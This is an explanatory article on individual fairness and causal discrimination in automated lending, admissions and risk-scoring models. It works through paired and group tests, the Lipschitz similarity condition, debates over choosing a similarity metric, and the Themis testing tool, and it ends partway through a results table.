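# Individual fairness and causal discrimination: testing whether a model's output changes with protected attributes

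## What it means for a decision to depend on a protected attribute

Individual fairness and causal discrimination are closely related ideas about when an automated decision wrongs a person. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar outputs. In its best-known mathematical form, the Lipschitz condition, two people's outputs can differ by no more than the distance between them on an agreed measure of similarity. Causal discrimination occurs when two people who differ only in race, sex or another protected attribute receive different outputs. Researchers, regulators and companies use both ideas to test systems that lend money, screen job applicants or admit students. They usually take one person's details, change something that should not matter, and check whether the output changes.

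Such a system contains a classifier, a model that maps a person's recorded features to a decision or to a score used for a decision. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of an actuary working for a parole board. She collects the ages, education and criminal records of past parolees, and notes which of them were reconvicted within five years. A learning algorithm searches those records for patterns and produces a model that predicts reconviction for prisoners awaiting a decision. Lenders predict default in much the same way. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists the common inputs to loan models: credit history and credit score, the purpose and size of the loan, income, employment, address and housing status, as well as age, gender and marital status.

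Several of those inputs are protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability that certain decisions must not depend on, under the law or an ethical rule. The prohibition varies with the attribute and the decision. Under the current US credit rule, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes as *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not normally consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. The same rule allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as applicants aged 62 or over do not lose points for their age.

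### Two loan rules

A decision can depend on race in more than one way, and two hypothetical loan applicants can illustrate the difference. Mara and Joan each ask a bank for $15,000. Both earn $50,000 a year and have paid every bill on time for three years. Mara is Black and lives in postcode 101, while Joan is white and lives in postcode 202.

The bank might use Rule A, which gives 40 points for a clean payment record and 30 for an income of at least three times the loan, and subtracts 20 if the applicant is Black. Anyone with 60 or more points is approved. Mara gets 50 points and is rejected, while Joan gets 70 and is approved. Or the bank might use Rule B, which awards the same points and doesn't use race, but subtracts 20 from anyone who lives in postcode 101. Mara again gets 50 points and Joan 70.

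A tester changes the race field on Mara's application from Black to white and leaves everything else the same. Her score rises to 70 under Rule A, and the bank approves her, but it stays at 50 under Rule B. This is a paired test, which compares a model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute or a cue to it. Rule A fails the test and Rule B passes. Mara can't tell which rule the bank used, because both reject her original application.

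In Rule B, postcode is a proxy for race. A proxy is a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, all with the same finances as Mara and Joan. Half are Black, and 450 of those 500 live in postcode 101. The other half are white, and 450 of those 500 live in postcode 202. Rule A rejects all 500 Black applicants. Rule B rejects 450 of them, plus the 50 white applicants who live in 101.

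A group test uses those totals to compare outcome rates between groups. A paired test examines one person at a time, and either test can fail a rule that the other passes. Rule B passes the paired test but approves 10% of Black applicants and 90% of white ones. Another rule, Rule C, deducts the 20 points from Black applicants in postcode 101 and from white applicants in postcode 202. It approves exactly 10% of each group, so it passes the group test, but changing the race field reverses the decision for every one of the 1,000 applicants.

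| Rule | Who loses 20 points | Decisions that change with the race field | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black applicants | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| B | Residents of 101 | 0 of 1,000 | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| C | Black residents of 101, white residents of 202 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 |

### Three questions, three kinds of test

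Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the rule uses race as an input, whether race affects the result through other features, and whether outcomes differ between racial groups.

The paired test on the race field shows whether the rule uses race. Tschantz says an input has "influence" if changing it changes the output for at least one setting of all the other inputs. A single such setting is enough to establish influence, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. For example, Rule A gives an applicant with missed payments 30 points if she is white and 10 if she is Black, and rejects her either way. A tester who sees only decisions, and tries only applicants like her, would wrongly clear the rule. This is a reason to run the edit over many inputs and report a causal discrimination score, which is the share of inputs whose output changes when only the chosen protected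 attributes change.

Tests for influence can disagree when decisions are random. For example, a lender might toss a coin for each application and approve Black applicants on heads and white applicants on tails. Race decides the outcome of any given toss, so a tester who fixes the toss and changes the race field finds influence. But every applicant has the same even chance of approval, so a tester who compares approval frequencies over many runs finds none. Tschantz, who discusses a model with this structure, places the fixed-toss comparison nearer to individual fairness and the comparison of frequencies nearer to fairness between groups.

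Whether race affects the result through other features is harder to determine, because the answer depends partly on facts outside the model. If segregation and unequal wealth steer Black families towards postcode 101, Mara might well have lived in 202 had she been white, and Rule B would have approved her. The paired test misses this possibility because it holds her postcode fixed. Tschantz contrasts influence with the "total effect" of a feature, which lets other features change in response to it. In his smallest example, a model outputs its second input, which always copies the first. Changing the first input has no effect on the output if the second is held fixed, but does change it if the second is allowed to follow.

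The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction, when editing an input changes the output but the total effect is zero. This happens if a model adds its two inputs together and, in the population, the second is always the negative of the first. Editing only the first changes the output, but the two normally cancel. Some researchers accept such cancelling as an excuse. That seems reasonable if the complaint is about people's outcomes, but too generous if the complaint is that a lender considered race at all.

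Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's output be the same if their protected attribute had been different, with its effects changed accordingly. Testing this needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about how race, for example, affects postcode, income and other features. Two testers with different assumptions can reach different verdicts on the same rule. The test can also miss proxies that the attribute does not cause. Tschantz mentions an employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs and so prefers people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health makes people more willing to do this work and lowers their medical costs, so the preference helps screen out workers with high costs even though neither trait causes the other.

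Whether groups fare differently is the easiest of the three questions to answer if the tester knows each applicant's race, since it only requires counting outcomes. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a university course chapter, does this for COMPAS, a score that informs bail decisions in Broward County, Florida. If a score of five or more out of ten counts as high risk, 57.6% of Black defendants and 33.1% of white defendants are labeled high risk. A group test like this finds a disparity but not its cause, so the gap alone does not establish that the score uses race. Two-year re-arrest rates in the same data also differ, at 52.3% for Black defendants and 39.1% for white defendants, and those rates partly reflect where and whom the police arrest.

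### How US law divides the ground

Under American law, Rule A is disparate treatment, because it openly treats people differently based on a protected attribute. Rule B may be disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The disparate-impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which Black workers challenged a power company's requirement that workers have a high school diploma or pass an intelligence test. According to FindLaw's summary, the Supreme Court found that the requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and were unrelated to job performance, and it did not require proof of intent.

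The justification for a rule matters as much as the gap it produces. If postcode 101 floods every spring and its residents default more often as a result, the bank can offer a justification for Rule B. Under the old credit regulation, it also faced the question of whether another rule would serve its business as well with less disparity. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical account by the National Consumer Law Center, compares the old wording, largely unchanged since 1977, with its replacement, which took effect on 21 July 2026. The new text states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. It treats neutral criteria as unlawful only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or harming people based on protected characteristics. Whether Rule B is lawful under that text therefore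 depends on why the bank chose the postcode, which a comparison of outputs cannot establish.

A fair housing group had already sued to overturn the rule when *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced another suit on 29 October. Disparate-impact claims over mortgages can still go forward under the Fair Housing Act, according to NCLC, and some state laws support them for other loans. But the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. For car loans and credit cards, then, federal enforcers now look mainly for different treatment, and the paired test is the obvious tool for finding it.

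### Withholding the attribute

A lender can pass that test by withholding the protected attribute from the model, a policy called fairness through unawareness. US credit law generally requires this for race and sex. In the simplest paired test, the tester changes the race field, but the model never receives that field, so its inputs stay the same and, apart from any randomness, so does its output. This holds for Rule B and for every other model that lacks the field, however closely its decisions follow race. A pass confirms that the lender kept race out of the inputs, but it does not show whether the model uses proxies for race.

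How much a model can infer about a removed protected attribute depends on the remaining data. Stanford MS&E 125 simulates 5,000 people in two groups, with a measure of repayment ability, a stand-in for postcode that tracks both ability and group, and an outcome that depends on ability and slightly on group. The groups' average predictions differ by 0.105 when a model receives all three features (group, ability and the postcode stand-in), and by 0.147 when it receives only the postcode stand-in. The second model also lacks the measure of ability, so it has to rely on postcode for that information too. Removing only the group column would leave a gap of roughly 0.04 under the simulation's assumptions. Unawareness can therefore shrink or enlarge a disparity, depending on which other features the model receives.

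Makhlouf and colleagues describe how St George's Hospital Medical School built an automated screen from records of earlier admissions rounds, in which human assessors had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. Applicants whose first language was not English made more of these mistakes, so the screen came to link race, birthplace and address with rejection. The link remained after later applicants' English improved, and a strong candidate could be rejected because of where she was born or lived. Deleting race from the data would still have left birthplace and address.

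Deleting every proxy is also impractical. Almost any feature correlates weakly with race, and Tschantz notes that several features can combine into a strong proxy even if none is a strong proxy alone. For example, the language a family speaks at home is a much better sign of immigration when combined with the country they live in. A proxy's strength also depends on the population, so a feature that does not predict race across a whole state may predict it well in the state's largest city. And some correlated features are legitimate to use. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is using it for its connection to the disease.

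A tester who suspects Rule B can still edit the postcode instead of the race field. If the tester changes Mara's postcode to 202, the bank approves her. This shows that the rule uses postcode, which the bank would probably admit. To call the result unfair to Mara, the tester must also assume that two people with the same finances but different addresses are alike for the purpose of a loan, and the bank may well dispute that assumption.

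## The 2012 proposal to treat similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed settling disputes like the one over Mara's postcode in advance. Their paper, *Fairness Through Awareness*, appeared in conference proceedings in 2012 and introduced the mathematical form of individual fairness. This definition relies on a similarity metric, a function that gives the distance between two people for a particular task. A distance of zero means that a decision-maker should treat them alike. A regulator or a civil rights organisation might set the metric, and anyone could inspect it. A lender could then pursue profit however it liked, provided that people who were close under the metric had similar chances of each outcome.

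"Fairness Through Awareness" takes its main example from a 2010 newspaper report. An advertising network sorted people into 66 marketing groups by tracking what they browsed and bought, and Capital One used the groups to choose which credit card to show a first-time visitor. Such a system can steer minority customers towards worse cards even if nobody records their race, because months of browsing history can serve as a proxy. The "awareness" in the title means knowing who is similar to whom, and the metric used to measure similarity may include protected attributes.

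### The Lipschitz condition

The metric d can never be negative, must be the same in both directions, and must put each person at distance zero from herself. The classifier, M, gives each person x a set of probabilities, written Mx, and then draws her outcome at random. For example, a bank might approve one applicant with probability 0.7 and reject her with probability 0.3. The Lipschitz condition requires, for every two people x and y, that

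D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is a distance between the two sets of probabilities.

Randomness matters because a certain yes and a certain no are 1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier that never randomises must therefore give the same decision to any two people less than 1 apart. If a chain of such people links the strongest applicant to the weakest, they must all get the same decision.

Dwork and colleagues considered two versions of D. Total variation is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability. When the only outcomes are approval and rejection, it is the difference between two people's chances of approval. The relative infinity distance uses ratios. For each outcome, the larger probability is divided by the smaller, and the distance is the logarithm of the largest ratio. If one applicant has a 1% chance of approval and another has 2%, total variation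 is 0.01, but the relative infinity distance is 0.69 because the second applicant's chance is twice the first's. If their chances are 50% and 51%, total variation is still 0.01, but the relative infinity distance is 0.02.

With the ratio version, the condition also generalises differential privacy, a standard under which adding one person's record to a database, or removing it, barely changes the probability of any published result.

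### An example with credit scores

Suppose a regulator defines the distance between two loan applicants with credit scores s and s′ as d = |s − s′|/100. Applicants with scores of 649 and 651 are then 0.02 apart. If a bank approves everyone who scores at least 650 and rejects everyone else, their probabilities of approval are 0 and 1. That difference is fifty times the 0.02 the condition allows.

The bank could instead let the probability of approval rise evenly from 0 at a score of 600 to 1 at 700. The two applicants would then have chances of 0.49 and 0.51, which differ by 0.02, exactly the limit. The difference in probability equals the limit for any two scores between 600 and 700, and the probability is constant outside that range, so the rule satisfies the condition under total variation.

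It fails under the relative distance. An applicant with 600 has no chance of approval, while one with 601 has a chance of one in a hundred, so the ratio of their chances is infinite. A gentler S-shaped curve, with approval probability 1/(1 + e^(−(s − 650)/100)), satisfies both versions. But it barely separates good risks from bad ones, giving an applicant with 600 a 38% chance and one with 700 a 62% chance.

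| Rule | Chance at 600 | At 649 | At 651 | At 700 | Total variation | Relative infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 650 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Even rise from 600 to 700 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| S-shaped curve | 0.38 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.62 | Passes | Passes |

The guarantee covers people's chances of approval, so their actual results can still look unfair. Under the even rise, an applicant with 620 has a 20% chance of approval and one with 680 has a 20% chance of rejection. If the bank draws separately for each, one time in 25 it will approve the weaker applicant and reject the stronger. If the bank instead approved everyone whose calculated probability is at least 0.5, it would bring back the cut-off at 650. Dwork and colleagues showed that a company can process an outcome further after the classifier has drawn it without breaking the condition,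 but this result doesn't cover replacing the draw with a threshold.

In the philosophical critique *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) cites Johnson and Jordan's objection that distance-based consistency would forbid useful sharp cut-offs in law, such as a minimum driving age. Someone a day short of the age hardly differs from someone who has just reached it. A lottery for licences around that birthday would satisfy the condition, but it would be much harder to administer and plan around. The objection applies equally to lenders, who may have good reasons to publish a fixed threshold.

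### Maximising profit under the condition

Many classifiers satisfy the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance of each outcome. To choose among them, Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker specify a loss L(x, a), which measures how bad it is to give outcome a to person x. The best fair classifier minimises the average loss while satisfying the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people. This is a linear program, meaning that the average loss and all the constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities, and standard methods solve such problems efficiently. The program can still be large, because 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs.

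Suppose the bank has two applicants. It expects to lose $1,000 by lending to the first, who has a score of 640, and to earn $3,000 by lending to the second, who has a score of 660. Without the constraint, it would approve only the second and expect to earn $3,000. The applicants are 0.2 apart, so under total variation their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.2. The bank then maximizes its expected profit, at $2,200, by approving the second applicant with certainty and the first with probability 0.8.

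If the amounts are reversed, so that the bank loses $3,000 on the weaker applicant and gains $1,000 on the stronger, it rejects the weaker applicant and approves the stronger only one time in five. The condition limits the gap between their chances of approval, and the bank's gains and losses determine whether it meets that limit by raising the weaker applicant's chances or lowering the stronger's.

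### When similar treatment gives equal group rates

The condition compares individuals, but meeting it sometimes guarantees that a model also passes a group test. Suppose three Black applicants have scores of 630, 650 and 670, and three white applicants have scores of 640, 660 and 680. Pairing them in order puts the two people in each pair 0.1 apart, so their chances of approval differ by at most 0.1, and the two groups' average chances also differ by at most 0.1. The even rise reaches this limit, with average approval chances of 50% for the Black applicants and 60% for the white applicants.

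The same argument works for any two groups and any way of pairing their members, and the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. This smallest average is called the Earthmover distance, after the work of moving one pile of earth into the shape of another. (If the groups differ in size, the pairing can split people into fractions.) Dwork and colleagues proved that, under total variation, the gap in group rates cannot exceed this distance for any classifier that satisfies the condition, and that some classifier reaches the limit if no two people are more than 1 apart. The condition therefore guarantees nearly equal rates only when the Earthmover distance between the groups is small.

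When it is large, the condition can allow serious harm, as the paper's example shows. Suppose a population of 1,000 includes a protected group of 100, and that 90 people in the group and 90 of the other 900 have low credit scores. A lender shows everyone with a low score an advertisement for a loan on worse terms, which seems defensible. But a lender that wants to avoid the protected group could replace that advertisement with a hostile message, which would drive away 90 of the 100 protected customers and keep 810 of the other 900. The condition permits this if the metric puts low and high scorers far apart.

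Dwork and colleagues offered a remedy they called fair affirmative action. It requires equal group rates, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, and relaxes it between the groups. The method matches each member of the protected group with people in the other group, keeping the distances short, and gives her the same chances as her matches. Another option is to change the metric. Someone who believes unequal schooling has hidden disadvantaged students' talent might place the strongest of them close to the strongest students elsewhere, whatever their test scores.

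### Practices that it blocks, and some that it allows

All 1,000 applicants in the earlier example have the same finances, so a metric that considers only finances puts every two of them at distance zero. They must all have the same chance of approval, and Rules A, B and C all fail. (Zero causal discrimination is the special case in which the metric puts two people at distance zero whenever they differ only in a protected attribute.)

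*Fairness Through Awareness* lists in an appendix the practices it is meant to prevent. The most obvious is an explicit penalty for belonging to a group, as in Rule A. A company can get the same effect with a proxy. For example, the stated preferences of a man's Facebook friends can indicate whether he is gay. Redlining uses addresses as a proxy, denying financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or belong to a minority. More generally, a company can refuse to serve any segment of customers in which a protected group is overrepresented, even if the group is a minority of that segment.

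Two further practices can pass a group test. In a "self-fulfilling prophecy", an employer fills its quota for a group with unqualified members, whose failure seems to justify excluding the group later. The Lipschitz condition prevents this if the metric puts the group's qualified members close to the qualified candidates the employer accepts from other groups. In "reverse tokenism", a bank rejects one outstanding white applicant so that it can point to her when a Black applicant complains. The condition rules this out too, because applicants very similar to her get loans.

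Each of these protections depends on the metric. If a regulator accepted postcode as a relevant difference, the metric could place Mara and Joan far apart, and Rule B could pass. The hostile advertisement also cuts off a segment in which the protected group is overrepresented, and it passes because the metric places low and high scorers far apart.

Other wrongs satisfy the condition under any metric. Fleisher imagines an admissions system that rejects everyone and another system that raises every defendant's risk score by the same unjustified amount. Both treat similar people similarly, yet the people affected have grounds to complain. A defender might reply that these systems are bad or unjust but not unfair. Fleisher answers that fairness often requires a justification that people could not reasonably reject, and the rejected students have received none. A profit-seeking bank has reasons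 not to reject everyone, but they come from its loss function, not from the condition. Paired tests also miss these wrongs, because they compare people's outputs only with each other.

### The problem of choosing a metric

Dwork and colleagues described justifying the metric as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally, the metric would capture the truth about who is similar. Failing that, they would accept society's best available approximation, as long as it was public and open to continual revision. They also noted that many institutions already use metrics of a kind. Lenders use credit scores, and some colleges combine grades with test results.

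Critics replied that this makes the proposal circular. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a report on a workshop of about fifty experts, wrote that defining an agreed metric would "itself seemingly require solving a non-trivial problem in fairness". Poe and El Mestari (2023) argued in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* that one must already know what fairness requires to define the distance between people. They therefore regard individual fairness as a tool for applying a conception of fairness that must come from somewhere else.

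Fleisher illustrates the point with two universities, each with a model that learns from past admissions. At the first, the model favours white applicants, and this predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. At the second, the model learns from a policy that adds points to Black applicants' test scores, partly because they have less access to test preparation. The metric there might count a white applicant with 1400 on the SAT, a standardised admissions test, as similar to a Black applicant with 1250. Either model could satisfy the Lipschitz condition under some metric. Most people would judge the two cases very differently, but the idea of similarity doesn't explain why.

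This is a strong objection to individual fairness as a definition of fairness, but a weaker one to its use as a test, because people often agree on a principle before they know whether a model follows it. In another of Fleisher's examples, a university has decided that family wealth should not count in admissions. Two applicants from the same school have similar grades and test scores, so the metric puts them 0.01 apart. The model gives the richer one a 0.9 probability of admission and the poorer one 0.7. The metric contains a moral judgement, but the university learns of the 0.2 gap only by testing the model. Fleisher grants that a metric could usefully collect such judgements and apply them consistently.

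The judgements must also specify how much each difference matters. If the regulator in the credit example forgot to divide by 100, any two different whole-number scores would be at least 1 apart. Under total variation, the condition would then permit any rule that used only the score, including the hard cut-off, even though the ordering of who is more similar to whom would be unchanged. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) observes that most research has tried to improve the distance but has under-specified the tolerance, which sets how close two people must be to count as similar.

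### Biased measurements and contested judgements

A metric can also inherit discrimination from the features it uses. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) gives the example of credit scores, which look objective but may encode past discrimination. Suppose two people are equally likely to repay, but one has a score of 630 and the other 670 because lenders denied the first person's family the chance to build a credit history. Under d = |s − s′|/100, they are 0.4 apart, so a classifier could give the first person a 40% chance of approval and the second 80% and still satisfy the condition.

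Chouldechova and Roth describe this as a gap between the features a system observes, such as SAT scores, and the qualities that should guide the decision, such as intelligence. Correcting a score requires an assumption about how the bias arose and how large it is. The regulator could add 40 points to the first person's score, but only if it knew that 40 was the right number. A public metric helps because affected people can at least see the features and challenge them.

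In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) doubt that society has a single view of similarity for the metric to approximate. They call similarity an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people understand it in different, sometimes conflicting ways depending on the context. Some of what makes two people similar is subjective or personal, so any practical measure will probably leave something out. They criticise Dwork and colleagues for writing that the metric could reflect the best approximation "as agreed upon by society", because the phrase hides the work of stating and testing the assumptions behind the metric.

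An experiment gives some idea of the disagreement. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 people in the United States 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two defendants in each pair had similar criminal records, but a model had labelled one low risk and the other high risk. Some participants saw only the criminal records, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. All judged whether the different labels were fair.

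Participants who saw only criminal histories called the difference fair 54% of the time. The figure was 56% for those who also saw race, 54% for sex and 58% for age, and none of the differences between conditions was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a similarity function should consider age and sex but ignore race. The ratings do not establish that distinction, and the researchers also relied on participants' written reasons and, for age, on legal arguments. The ratings are better evidence of a basic disagreement, since even participants who saw no demographic information split almost evenly on whether it was fair to give two defendants with similar records opposite labels.

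Fleisher argues that for some tasks no accurate metric can exist. In one example, Bridget and Claire have the same grades and the same SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and an admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. This makes her application slightly better, but the committee may reasonably remain undecided. If the metric measures each candidate's distance from an ideal student, and indecision means equal distance, then Bridget must be exactly as far from the ideal as Claire both before and after the retake. But the retake moved Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can meet both requirements.

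The argument works only if indecision is treated as exact equality. A regulator could assign the three applications slightly different distances and accept a small error, as exam boards do when they add up marks for different skills. The metric would then be usable, but it would misrepresent the committee's values. Fleisher considers replacing distances with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom, but a ranking would not record how large the differences are, so it would constrain a classifier less. He recommends using individual fairness alongside group tests, which do not require measuring how similar two people are.

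### Learning a metric from people's judgements

People may be able to recognise similar cases even if they cannot write down a formula for similarity. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposed building a metric by questioning a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the task well. Few people can consistently assign exact distances, such as 0.23, to hundreds of pairs of applicants. It is easier to say whether Ana is more like Ben or more like Carla. Ilvento's method therefore uses many of these comparisons, called triplet queries, and few questions that require a number.

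The method starts by choosing a reference person, Ana. The arbiter's comparisons rank everyone else by distance from her, and a few numerical answers then set the scale. Suppose Ben is 0.1 from Ana and Carla is 0.3 from her. Ben and Carla must be at least 0.2 apart, because otherwise the route from Ana to Carla through Ben would be shorter than the direct one. Their true distance could be as high as 0.4, but the method uses 0.2. This is safe because underestimating a distance only makes the Lipschitz condition stricter. Repeating the process with other reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair recovers more of the true metric.

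For 1,000 people, sorting by distance from one reference person takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, and the number of numerical answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people or with the precision required. However, the method makes strong assumptions about the arbiter. She must be free of explicit bias, answer consistently, and not change her mind. If there are several arbiters, they must all agree. Ilvento also gives a version that tolerates limited errors and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide.

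Fleisher worries that arbiters' errors may all be biased in the same direction. Collecting more answers will average out random mistakes, but if most arbiters unconsciously see a Black applicant as less similar to a successful white one than she really is, more answers will only entrench that bias in the metric. He suggests checking the result with group tests, which can reveal a pattern that no single comparison shows.

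In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed how to learn a metric from triplet queries alone, without numerical answers, even when people make random mistakes. They assume that people usually pick the closer person and make more mistakes when the two distances are nearly equal. They also assume the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which weights features and combinations of features by their importance. Their algorithm makes a first estimate of the metric and then repeatedly adjusts it to fit the answers better.

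The researchers trained classifiers to be fair under the learned metric, then compared their fairness under that metric with their fairness under the true one. The difference was less than 1% on every data set reported in the main paper, including records of credit card default. But the researchers simulated the answers from a random metric they generated for each data set, rather than asking people, so the experiments could not detect the kind of bias that concerns Fleisher. They also used half of all possible triplets, which for a simulated data set of only 120 people is more than 400,000 answers, far more than a panel of experts could give.

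Kim and colleagues' method does not require learning the whole metric, so it works even if the metric is too complicated to learn. They ask experts for the distance between the two people in each of a small random sample of pairs, and require the Lipschitz condition to hold only on average within large sets of pairs. One set might pair nurses from one district with nurses from another. If the nurses' average distance is 0.05, their average difference in score may be no more than 0.05 plus a small allowance. The number of expert judgements needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so a regulator can check many overlapping sets at once.

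The sets need to be finer than whole racial groups. In Kim and colleagues' loan example, one group has better credit than another on average, so comparing the two whole groups would allow a large gap in scores. A lender could then favour unqualified members of the first group over qualified members of the second. Comparing the qualified members of one group with those of the other prevents this, if the available features can identify them.

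In exchange, individuals lose some protection. Suppose the pairs in a set are 0.01 apart on average and the allowance is another 0.01. The method then guarantees that at least 80% of those pairs exceed their permitted difference by no more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. The remaining pairs may exceed it by more, and a person whose situation is too rare to fall into any large set has no guarantee.

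All these methods assume one correct metric. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) considers communities that disagree about which people are similar and how large a gap in scores is acceptable. Take four people with scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One community might allow a gap of at most 1/6 between the first and second people, and between the third and fourth. Another might apply the same limit only to the second and third. A developer can meet either standard by moving each score at most 1/12, but meeting both requires moves of up to 1/4 because all three gaps must shrink. Shah proved that, for n people, committing to a model before knowing which standard applies can require moving scores up to n − 1 times as far as waiting to find out.

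A developer could partly avoid this problem by giving each community its own standard. But if each standard compares only members of the same community, a model could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 and still meet every standard. Preventing that requires comparing members of different communities, and Shah notes that choosing a rule for those comparisons is another value judgement.

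## Twenty income and credit classifiers tested by changing race and sex

Testing only whether a program responds to race or sex avoids most of the argument about similarity. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) treated discrimination as a fault that software engineers could test for automatically. Its tool, Themis, generates made-up applicants, runs them through a program, changes the chosen attributes and counts how often the decision changes. Themis needs a list of the input fields and their possible values, but not the program's code or training data. It also doesn't need the right decision for each applicant, because it only compares the program's outputs with one another.

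### Two scores that can disagree

The main output of Themis is the causal discrimination score. For a chosen set of attributes, the score is the share of all possible inputs for which changing one or more of those attributes, and nothing else, can change the program's decision. If an attribute has several values, an input counts if at least one of them changes the decision.

Themis also computes a group score, which is the highest approval rate for any value of the attribute minus the lowest. A program that approves 65% of "purple" applicants and 23% of "green" ones has a group score of 42%. With two races and two age brackets, the score compares the highest and lowest rates among the four groups. Both scores give every possible combination of field values equal weight, whether or not any applicant has that combination.

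Galhotra and colleagues invented a loan program to show how the group and causal scores can differ. It approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, so the group score is zero. To calculate the causal score, suppose that the lottery depends on the applicant's name and is unrelated to savings, so the same application always gets the same answer. The richest 30% of applicants would all get loans if they were green, but 70% of them would be refused if they were purple, which is 21% of all applicants. The remaining applicants would all be refused if they were green, but 30% of them would get loans if they were purple, which is another 21%. Changing color would therefore change the decision for 42% of applicants, which is the causal score.

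Brun's *Bias in Software Systems* gives a starker case, in which the lender approves only green applicants in Europe and only purple ones in Asia. This works like Rule C.

### Why the group score cannot be larger

The same arithmetic proves that the exact group score never exceeds the exact causal score. For an attribute with two values, the causal score is a + b, where a is the share of applicants whom the program would approve only as purple and b is the share whom it would approve only as green. Everyone else gets the same decision either way and adds equally to both approval rates, so the group score is the difference between a and b, which cannot be more than their sum. In the loan example, a and b are both 21%.

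When the attribute has more than two values, the comparison is between the groups with the highest and lowest approval rates. The gap between their rates is at most the share of combinations of values in the other fields for which the program approves a member of the first group and rejects a member of the second. Changing the attribute changes the decision for each of these combinations, so they all count towards the causal score.

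The proof depends on using every combination of inputs, which makes the groups identical apart from the chosen attribute. Real groups also differ in other ways. Among the 1,000 applicants in the postcode example, Rule B has a group score of 80% and a causal score of zero.

### Estimating the score from a sample

Even a short application form allows too many combinations to test them all, so Themis estimates the causal score by sampling:

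1. Choose a random value for every field, with each possible input equally likely, and record the program's decision.
2. Hold the other fields fixed and try the other values of the chosen attributes, stopping as soon as the decision changes.
3. Add one to the count if it changed.
4. After a minimum number of sampled inputs, divide the count by the number sampled, r, to get an estimate p.
5. Calculate the margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/r), and stop if it is below the limit the user set. Otherwise, draw another input.

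The value of z depends on how confident the user wants to be, and is about 2.576 for 99% confidence. Suppose the estimate is 11% and the user accepts a margin of five percentage points. Then r must be at least (2.576/0.05)² × 0.11 × 0.89, or about 260 sampled inputs. If the attribute has two values, that means about 520 runs of the program. The worst case is a score of 50%, which needs about 660 inputs. The required sample doesn't grow with the number of possible applicants, but it grows quickly as the margin shrinks. In the 11% example, a margin of one point requires about 6,500 inputs.

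The stopping rule is weakest when no decision has changed. Both p and the calculated margin are then zero, so Themis stops at the minimum sample. With a minimum of 100 inputs, a program whose true score is 3% would produce no changes about one time in 21.

Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, demonstrated a later version of the tool on a toy loan program simple enough to score by hand. The program approves green and orange applicants only if they earn more than $50,000. It approves applicants of other races unless they earn between $50,000 and $100,000. Race changes the decision in the two lower income bands but not in the top one. If the three bands are equally likely, the exact causal score is two-thirds, and Themis estimated 66.9%. Every race has the same approval rate, so the group score for race is zero. Themis also lists the pairs of applicants that received different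 decisions, which helps a programmer trace the cause.

### What Themis found

Galhotra and colleagues tested twenty classifiers trained on two public data sets. Adult describes about 45,000 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the classifiers predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. German Credit describes 1,000 borrowers, and the classifiers predicted whether each had good or bad credit. Eight classifiers used standard methods. The other twelve used four methods designed to avoid discrimination by constraining a logistic regression, changing how a decision tree splits the data, or altering the training data.

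The results for Adult were as follows. "For sex" and "for race" mark the attribute that the designers' method was set to protect.

| Classifier | Race, group | Race, causal | Sex, group | Sex, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained logistic regression, for sex | 2.10% | 2.25% | 3.80% | 3.80% |
| Constrained logistic regression, for race | 2.10% | 1.13% | 8.90% | 7.20% |
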